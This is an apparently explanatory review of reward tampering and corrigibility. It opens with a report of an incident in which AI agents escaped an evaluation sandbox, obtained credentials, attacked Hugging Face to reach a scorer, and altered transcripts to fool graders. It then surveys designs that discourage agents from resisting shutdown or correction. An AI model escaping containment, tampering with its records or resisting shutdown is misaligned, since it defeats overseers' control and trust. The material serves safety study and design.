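The agents got furthest into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. In one run, agents escaped their test environment and moved through connected OpenAI systems. In a separate run, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI, this also let them into part of its cloud computing systems, where they obtained credentials for several internal services and may have exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure to the internet.

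An agent that controls the systems behind an evaluation may be able to change how the evaluation works, much as the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid world can flip the switches that set its reward. OpenAI could still stop the evaluation, and did so after investigating an alert that this activity had set off, so gaining this access didn't amount to goal capture. The events do expose a weakness in relying on short episodes for safety, because ending an agent's run limits what that agent can gain but doesn't remove the tools and access it has left for its successors.

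### What the agents hoped to find

The agents had no clear plan for using what they found at Hugging Face. Many hoped to find code from the scorer, or records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
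|---|---|
| The scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, the labelling model classified about 60 as having the scorer as their main reason, and about 30 as having solutions or records. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes agents' attempts to cheat by finding solutions online. Most of the agents had both reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. But the scorer is the more likely target, because the agents could already work out their flags and many were confident that their tasks had no honest solution. A stolen answer would have been of little use to them, since they needed a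 way to make the flag look earned.

The agents reasoned mostly about automated systems and seldom about people. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and in every case the investigators saw, the agent wanted to fool the scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, although one gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

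The agents didn't try to disguise their written reasoning, where a grader with the full transcript could have read their plans to cheat. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the agents not to worry about this, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, the agents concealed things mainly where they had learned that a grader might look.

The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had suggested it complied. A more typical agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents behaved more as if they were pursuing a score on the task in hand than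 as if they were seeking influence. An influence-seeker, an agent that wants developers to keep using it, would have taken much more care to hide from people.

### Giving up a run for the group

Many of the agents' experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them, and recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. Some agents volunteered to disable their own target programs to see whether an easier version would replace them, knowing that they would almost certainly fail if it didn't. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers, when they could no longer use it.

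An agent that wanted only its own reward would refuse such an experiment if it had any chance of passing, because it would risk that chance and get nothing in return. If it had no chance, it would have no reason to refuse or to agree. One poisoned agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The sacrifice is rational only if the agent also values what the others will learn from it.

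The value an agent places on another agent's pass can be tiny and still lead it to volunteer. Suppose the result of an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 500 agents, producing five extra passes on average. An agent with a 1 percent chance of passing should then volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/500 of its own. The sacrifices are therefore weak evidence of strong altruism, especially since the recruiters sought out agents that had little to lose.

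Agents with better prospects were sometimes more careful. The agent that first proposed sending out information about the scorer later prepared a more ambitious experiment. Before submitting, it estimated that its existing flag had an over 90 percent chance of being right and that the experiment had an over 10 percent chance of spoiling its submission, so it deleted the experiment. Another agent had promised to disable its target, then tried to delay by two hours. A third agent told it that it was already poisoned and that the information would save hundreds of others. The second agent weighed its reluctance to throw away its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the group. It decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

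Training probably explains some of this concern for others. OpenAI trains its models to divide work and share information through an official collaboration tool. After the incident, it found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels when the tool was switched off during training, and that training had reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. An agent with this history might help others out of habit, as Turner's robot grabs rubbish. It might also treat messages from other agents as instructions, and a quarter of the 100 agents in the table had received an assignment.

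In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thinks the agents acted roughly as functional decision theory would predict. In this theory, an agent chooses as if deciding for every copy that reasons the same way. Even a selfish agent that doesn't yet know how its own run will go can do better under a policy where any copy with nothing to lose helps the others. An agent following this policy might give up its run even though it wants only its own reward.

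Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that left the shared work to others while concentrating on their own tasks at the group's expense, which fits this account. But a trained habit of cooperating would produce the same behaviour without any such theory, and the reasoning that the investigators published is about peers and the collective rather than policies for copies.

Persistence also accounts for part of the agents' conduct. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and turned to less acceptable methods as they went on. Training had sometimes rewarded them for this. One agent had to recreate a program that it could only query, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the interface didn't allow, so it took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded.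 Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. A habit of finishing tasks by any means would explain why agents carried on after deciding that their tasks were impossible, but not why some abandoned their own tasks to help with others'.

The desire for one's own reward therefore explains the behavior of the agent that deleted its experiment better than that of the volunteers, unless the volunteers reasoned about their copies as Mowshowitz suggests. A simpler explanation is that training had rewarded persistence, cheating and cooperation at different times, and the impossible tasks brought out all three together. Whether agents act for themselves or for a group matters for deterrence, because a controller can discourage a selfish agent by making a failed attempt ruin its run, but this does little against a group in which agents whose own runs are already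 hopeless take the risks for everyone else.

### The inquiry and its critics

OpenAI first invited the investigators to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. The transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity, and Wijk and colleagues learned on the third visit that agents had successfully altered their records. They believe that their final collection covers a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July.

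The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded everything after 13 July, including the events of 19 July. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers, so they couldn't test the agents' motives by changing the situation, for example by telling that model that nobody would read its transcript. They had to infer the motives from what the agents had written and done.

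OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account except the scope and terms of the inquiry, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

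Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. It described the malicious change with the harmless-sounding label but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the matter, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk calls the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends heavily on this analysis, so it may understate how often they tried.

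Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the inquiry covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He considers the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects commercial secrecy as an excuse, because outside experts can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also protect their intellectual property. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, objects that no regulator oversees or licenses such work.

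An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in, supported publishing their findings, and would use what it had learned to improve future investigations. The investigators praised OpenAI for answering their questions and sharing more data when they asked. Platformer points out that no law required the company to make this much detail public. According to Fortune, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists in July that the company was still investigating, and the company had promised a technical report. When that report appeared, Mowshowitz was disappointed that it contained so little reflection on OpenAI's decisions and safety culture.

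The Decoder reported that before METR published its findings, it had called for investigations into both the motives behind serious misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but not its origins in training, so OpenAI's own account of the training has no outside check.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate review, in which METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The terms were stricter than before in one respect, because the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expect future reviews to be more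 open.

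## Objectives designed so that tampering gains nothing

Guards, penalties and monitoring make tampering harder or riskier, but the agent still has a reason to try. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents spent days looking for a way round a check that didn't exist. Several theoretical designs instead change what the agent optimises, so that it would gain nothing by altering its reward function, inputs or feedback, even if it could. Most of these designs replace the incentive to tamper with a new incentive, and all rest on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

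### Judging the future by today's reward function

A standard agent that rewrites its reward function collects whatever the new function pays from then on. Everitt and colleagues trace a remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. The agent scores every plan with the reward function it has now, including the part of the plan that follows a rewrite. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, Θ_t the reward settings in force at that step, and k the present step. The standard agent maximises the expected sum, over all later steps, of

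R(S_t; Θ_t).

The redesigned agent maximises the expected sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k).

In the earlier grid world, the settings start out rewarding rocks (+1) and penalising diamonds (−1) by mistake. The table shows the reward at each step for three plans, once the agent has finished moving things.

| Plan | What the agent then gathers | Score by the settings then in force | Score by today's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
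| Flip the diamond switch | Both rocks and the diamond | 3 | 1 |
| Leave the settings alone | Both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user | The diamond | 1 | −1 |

The standard agent flips the switch to get a reward of 3. The redesigned agent has no reason to, because the current settings penalise the diamond it would fetch afterwards. But visiting the user, as the controller intends, is the worst plan for this agent, because the correction would make it work against its current goal. So it avoids both the user and the switches, and gathers rocks. Stephen Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour in 2008, arguing that a capable agent will protect its goal from change because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it.

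The agent protects its settings only because it foresees that new settings would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores this effect. It plans as if it would keep choosing actions by today's settings even if they were changed. It therefore expects to gather both rocks under all three plans, and has no reason to prevent an edit or to make one. The user's square lies directly in its path, so the agent walks over it, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. But it has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have gathered the rocks.

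An agent that ignores future edits can waste effort. It may spend several steps carrying rocks to the goal area, receive new settings, and then carry the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. It also takes no care to protect its goal from accidents. For this reason, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) came to a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. They were concerned that an agent might damage its own goal, whereas the grid world also includes a controller who needs to correct that goal. Whether the agent should foresee edits or ignore them depends on whether the controller is more worried about an accidental change or about a mistake that nobody can fix.

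Some learning algorithms may already differ in how they treat future edits. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action as if the best actions will follow it, tends to ignore them, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, tend to account for them.

For either agent, the settings must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read the settings, for example, an agent might change them to convince the others that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the settings. For an agent that foresees edits, the settings must also contain no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might tamper with them to learn something from the user's reaction.

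*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that protecting a goal from change can do harm even if the goal is good. An agent that regards its goal as settled, and trusts its ability to pursue it, expects to lose something whenever people might override it. A goal of human welfare gives the agent a strong reason not to kill anyone, but a much weaker reason not to manipulate the few people who oversee it. Suppose 1,000 people out of 8 billion can override the agent, and that manipulating them would destroy their welfare but nobody else's. Total welfare would fall by one part in 8 million, so manipulation would serve the agent's goal if freedom from oversight let it raise the total by more than that.

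This calculation assumes that the agent adds up everyone's welfare equally and sees no value in being corrected. Clark considers the second assumption the most important to relax. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep those overseers, however few they are.

### Making the objective something to learn

An agent could expect to benefit from correction if it didn't know its objective and had to learn it from people. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward the controller intends and treats feedback only as evidence about that reward. Forging the feedback would gain the agent nothing, since it would spoil the evidence without changing the controller's wishes. In the grid world, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds and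 fetches the diamond.

This agent does have a reason to seek more informative feedback. Controllers would usually want that, but an agent could also get information by forcefully interrogating people. The designer must also specify how people's wishes lead to their feedback, because the agent never observes the wishes and so cannot learn this relationship itself. Designers often assume that people act more or less sensibly to get what they want. Feedback from someone the agent has deceived or threatened would not fit that assumption, so the agent could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

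Counterfactual learning avoids the need for such a rule. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains it with an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope. The agent can only find out what the note contains if the person wrote it an hour ago, but it can write the note itself if the person isn't due to write it for another hour. If the agent must instead maximise the reward that the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it could still forge a note, but the forgery would not be evidence of what the person would have written.

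More generally, the designer picks a harmless default behavior, and the agent pursues the objective that people would have given it if it had behaved that way. The default in the grid world could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward to diamonds, so it fetches the diamond. A recommender system that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist would pursue what he would have wanted if it had left him alone.

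The agent has to predict how people would have behaved in circumstances that never arose, which can take a great deal of computation. It may also ignore real corrections. Suppose the agent's work pollutes a river, and the controller adds a penalty for pollution in response. If the agent had followed its default, it would not have polluted the river and the controller might not have added the penalty, so the agent could disregard the penalty.

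### When an agent can bias what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues work out when an agent that learns its objective can also steer it. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking rewards are easier to obtain. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what each parent would say.

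| What the child knows about the parents | What the choice of parent does | Term |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Only reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | May change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Determines the answer | Riggable |

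With an uninfluenceable process, the objective depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change. An unriggable process meets the weaker condition that no action changes the objective the agent expects to end up with on average. Direct and counterfactual learning are both designed to be uninfluenceable.

A riggable process can lead an agent to make choices that are bad by every objective it might have. Suppose that asking the mother incurs a penalty of 1, and that the child knows what each parent will say. The child asks the mother and gets 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would lead to a reward of only 1. But asking the father avoids the penalty, so it is better whichever career is right. It gives 10 instead of 9 if banking is right, and 1 instead of 0 if medicine is right. By asking the mother, the child gives up reward to choose its own objective. Armstrong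 and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, while for any riggable process one can relabel the rewards so that the best policy does.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of a reward for a White win stays at one half, so the agent hasn't rigged the process. But it now gets the reward if it loses, which is much easier than winning.

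Armstrong and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning in a small grid version of the careers example, taking the mother's answer as the correct one. In one test, both parents would have said doctor. The agent with the riggable process never asked, because the answer would have committed it to the career with the smaller reward. It kept giving equal weight to both careers and went for the money, which earned it 4.9 by its own objective but −0.1 by the correct one. A counterfactual agent went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. In another test, each parent was equally likely to give either answer. The agent with the riggable process asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the correct objective, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

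These environments are tiny, and their rewards were chosen to make the point. A more basic difficulty is that, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle in advance what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent". This protects the objective from the agent partly by limiting the controller's power to revise it. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its objective but ignores possible future changes to the learning process. The controller could then replace a faulty process without the agent resisting.

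### An off switch for an uncertain agent

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea of an uncertain agent to shutdown. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan worth U to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

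Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person will stop the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch working. The next table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot and adds the highest rate of human error at which waiting is still better than acting at once, if the person errs equally often on good and bad plans.

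| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Gain from waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | None |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person is perfectly rational, a robot never does worse by waiting for them to allow its plan or switch it off than by acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, because it learns something about the plan from the person's decision. It would learn nothing about the plan from being switched off by lightning, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to that.

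A robot that is nearly certain has little to gain from consulting a person who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and so give the probability that a person lets the plan go ahead as 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person approves a plan worth 10 about 88 percent of the time and a plan worth −20 about 2 percent of the time. The robot that is 80 percent confident then waits, because waiting is worth about 7.0 and acting is worth 4. At 99 percent confidence, waiting is worth 8.7 and acting is worth 9.7, so the robot bypasses the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the person's rationality is limited, a robot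 will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would then be bad at choosing plans to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more options.

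The game also allows only one move, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, use them to learn what the person wants and then decide for itself. A robot that keeps learning about the person would also move down the table, towards the rows where it gains little by waiting. That causes no harm if the robot has learned correctly, so the incentive to defer depends heavily on whether its beliefs are right.

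### When the robot's model of people is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a robot's reward function contains a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of games, the error flips a sign in the reward function, so the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. It therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all games. This is an average loss of 2.5 per game, which outweighs anything the person could gain in the other games.

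Telling the faulty robot to shut down doesn't help, because it treats the instruction as evidence about whether the action is worth 2 or 54 and carries on in either case. The robot is uncertain, as the off-switch game requires, but none of the possibilities it considers is true. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had made a similar objection with an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants would satisfy people more, and willing to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

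Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. This gives a value of 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The approach fails if the robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the shutdown instruction isn't available, because the faulty robot will take that route.

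Another proposed safeguard has the robot obey every order during a trial period, and keep obeying afterwards if it predicted those orders badly. Carey describes a case where this fails, in which the robot cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It predicts every order correctly during the trial because the two actions look the same to it, and afterwards it always performs the bad one.

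The theorem and the counterexample are consistent because the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are correct. But people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong, possibly with those beliefs. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and learning alone doesn't guarantee that.

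### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

Indifference methods try to remove that incentive by paying the agent for whatever it loses when people intervene. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, add a one-off correction when the controller replaces the agent's goal:

correction = best expected reward under the old goal − expected reward under the new goal.

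Suppose an agent expects 50 more units of reward from its old goal and 20 from its new one. When its goal is changed, it receives a correction of 30, for a total of 50. If it expects 80 from the new goal, the correction is −30 and the total is still 50. The agent therefore has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about, so it fully pursues the old goal until the change and the new goal afterwards.

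Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and the robot can tell whether a guest is old enough by looks two times out of three. It loses 1 reward each time it asks for identification. Staff check one guest in a hundred, and the robot also loses 1 if they find that it made a wrong decision. It earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. The robot earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. A correction to its reward between the two jobs cancels the gain from the extra drink sales, and the robot goes back to judging guests by their looks.

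Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose counting rewards only for the guests the staff check. The robot then behaves as if the staff were going to check everyone, even though they check only 1 percent. This works only if the robot cannot influence which guests the staff choose.

An agent could also tamper with the correction itself. It would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the correction, so its objective gives it no reason to protect it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest changing the formula slightly so that the agent has a small reason to keep the correction.

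### How indifference fails

Soares and colleagues tested indifference on an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted an objective that met five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
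5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down makes it hard to meet both the second and third conditions. If the reward is too low, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Compensation adjusts the reward so that the agent expects to do exactly as well if the button is pressed as if it isn't, whatever the agent does beforehand. As a result, the agent ranks its actions by how well they would serve its normal goal if nobody pressed the button.

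This leads the agent to neglect its own ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take slightly more work. That would slow its progress toward its normal goal, and its compensation would cover any loss from failing to shut down properly. The agent therefore won't do even slightly more work to make the machines obey the button, which breaks the fourth condition.

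Compensation can also lead the agent to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands on heads, so the normal goal is worth 10 whenever the button isn't pressed. The compensation for a press is set to match that value, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands. It could do the same with any bad news. An agent without access to its button could commit itself to destructive acts after bad luck so that people would press it.

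Carey found that a simpler version of compensation was also brittle. His robot got full compensation once it reached a point where people could shut it down. If avoiding that point carried even a small penalty, the robot went there and accepted shutdown, but if avoiding it brought a small gain, perhaps because the robot could reuse the button's parts, the robot stayed away and the large losses returned.

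Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but they consider the machinery problem harder because it follows directly from compensating the agent. They add that designers would still have to define shutdown. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped all its machines at once, and might need days to dismantle the work safely. They suggest that a solution may require an agent that doesn't maximise a utility function. Clark cites a later proposal in this direction by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which deliberately gives the agent incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't rank some pairs of outcomes.

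### Rewarding what the agent believes

None of these changes stops an agent from falsifying the reward function's inputs, as the grid-world agent did by filling its view with fake diamonds. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent score its model of the world instead of its observations. He compares this to caring about his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film shows him things that aren't happening, but it doesn't change what he believes about the dogs.

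An agent built this way learns a model of its environment from both its actions and its observations, then calculates its reward from what the model implies about the world. A delusion box can change what the agent observes, but the agent knows it switched the box on. It may still try the box to learn how it works, as Hibbard allows in a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), but it gains no lasting reward from observations it doesn't believe.

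In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, the agent starts with a clear view, so it can learn where the real diamonds are. Adding fake diamonds changes its view without changing its belief about the real ones, so a reward based on that belief doesn't rise. They also consider a reward function that depends on the agent's full history of actions and observations. The simplest version would give reward only if the agent had taken exactly the right steps so far. That would prevent tampering, but a designer who already knew the right steps could program them in directly.

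When reward is based on an agent's beliefs, the agent may tamper with the model that produces them. Suppose the model records 90 percent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and an update reverses the order to (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then calculate reward as if the confidence were 10 percent, even though the belief hasn't changed. An agent that foresees this may resist updates to its model, including ones meant to improve it. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no such incentive, as long as the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

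The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could find beliefs that score well for the wrong reasons, which is a form of specification gaming. In Hibbard's proposal, the designer has to describe the things that matter, such as particular people or their health, before knowing how the agent will represent them, and the description may match nothing in the agent's model. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress. Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples but no general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some reward functions based on the state of the world would directly favour self-delusion, so basing reward on beliefs does not by itself rule it out.

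### Why a protected objective can still be wrong

Most of these designs prevent the agent's actions from affecting the standard used to judge them, and Everitt and colleagues identify two ways to do this. The agent can judge the future by something it has now, such as today's reward settings or today's model of the world, because its later actions can't change what these are today. Or it can judge the future by a fact it never controlled, such as what the controller really wants or would have asked for. The first approach is easier to build, but the designer must decide how the agent treats later changes to the standard. The second lets the agent plan for corrections before they come, but it is harder to specify and takes more computation. Indifference methods let the agent affect the standard but try to cancel the gain from changing it.

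Designers can combine these approaches in an agent that bases its reward on its beliefs, judges the future by its current reward function and ignores later edits to both. Under the assumptions above, the agent would have no incentive to tamper with its reward function or the inputs to it. However, these results describe ideal planners with a stated objective, and ordinary training may not produce such an agent.

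Even an agent built exactly to this design would pursue whatever objective it had. In the CoastRunners boat race, it would circle the lagoon just as the original agent did, because the current score rewards that. It wouldn't resist the researchers changing the score, but they would still have to notice the problem and write a better score.

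## Training and engineering measures tried so far

The designs in the previous section need an agent that plans for a stated objective. Developers can't write such an objective into a neural network, but they can change the training feedback, the instructions the model reads during training, and the systems it can access. Some of these measures greatly reduced tampering in small experiments, but they usually relied on something hard to supply in practice, such as a supervisor who can tell in advance which actions will turn out well.

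### Asking about a different action

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action that corrupts the feedback is itself scored with the corrupted feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by separating the action taken from the action scored. At each step, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. The score accounts for that action's long-term effects, and training uses it to make the action more or less likely.

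Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or to tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. The table shows the average score used in training for each action.

| Action scored | Agent asks about the action it takes | Agent asks about an independent action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

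In the right-hand column, half of all scores include the extra 10, whichever action the agent asked about. Both averages therefore rise by 5, and work keeps its lead of 1. In one version of the algorithm, each update to the network is

step size × score received × gradient of log π(k),

where π(k) is the probability of the action k that the agent asked about. Over the policy's own choices these gradients average zero, so a bonus that doesn't depend on k cancels out. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is then the same as if tampering were impossible.

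The proof requires tampering to change every score by the same amount. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only their own scores, such as persuading the supervisor to approve of manipulation. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, though they suspect that a weaker one would be enough. The supervisor must also judge actions without seeing their results, because the agent often takes a different action from the one being judged.

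### A score made of blocks

Most simulated environments deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, so they are useless for studying tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a three-dimensional world that stores the score in the positions of two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts only the next score, while moving the other corrupts every later score.

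In the main test of decoupled approval, an agent collected small apples worth 1 each. It could also stand on a sensor to unlock a room containing a large apple that was worth 10 and ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
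| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from the blocks, so its 6 percent rate presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement came from the simpler change in the second row. An agent that seeks approval for its current action has no reason to look for the blocks, so it collected apples as intended and tampered when it happened to come across a block. Decoupling therefore matters most when opportunities to tamper lie on the way to the goal.

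The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had learned from the true reward, so the results don't show how well people would supervise. Each figure also averages only two training runs. Later work kept the approval but dropped the separate question. *MONA* describes decoupled approval as a similar method that needs stronger assumptions.

### Rewarding a forecast

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An overseer scores each step by how useful they expect it to be, and training uses only that score and any immediate reward for the step, ignoring later rewards. A step that prepares a future hack therefore earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack as long as they see no merit in the step that prepares for it.

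Farquhar and colleagues tested this on tampering in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, which has two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and nearly double its reward.

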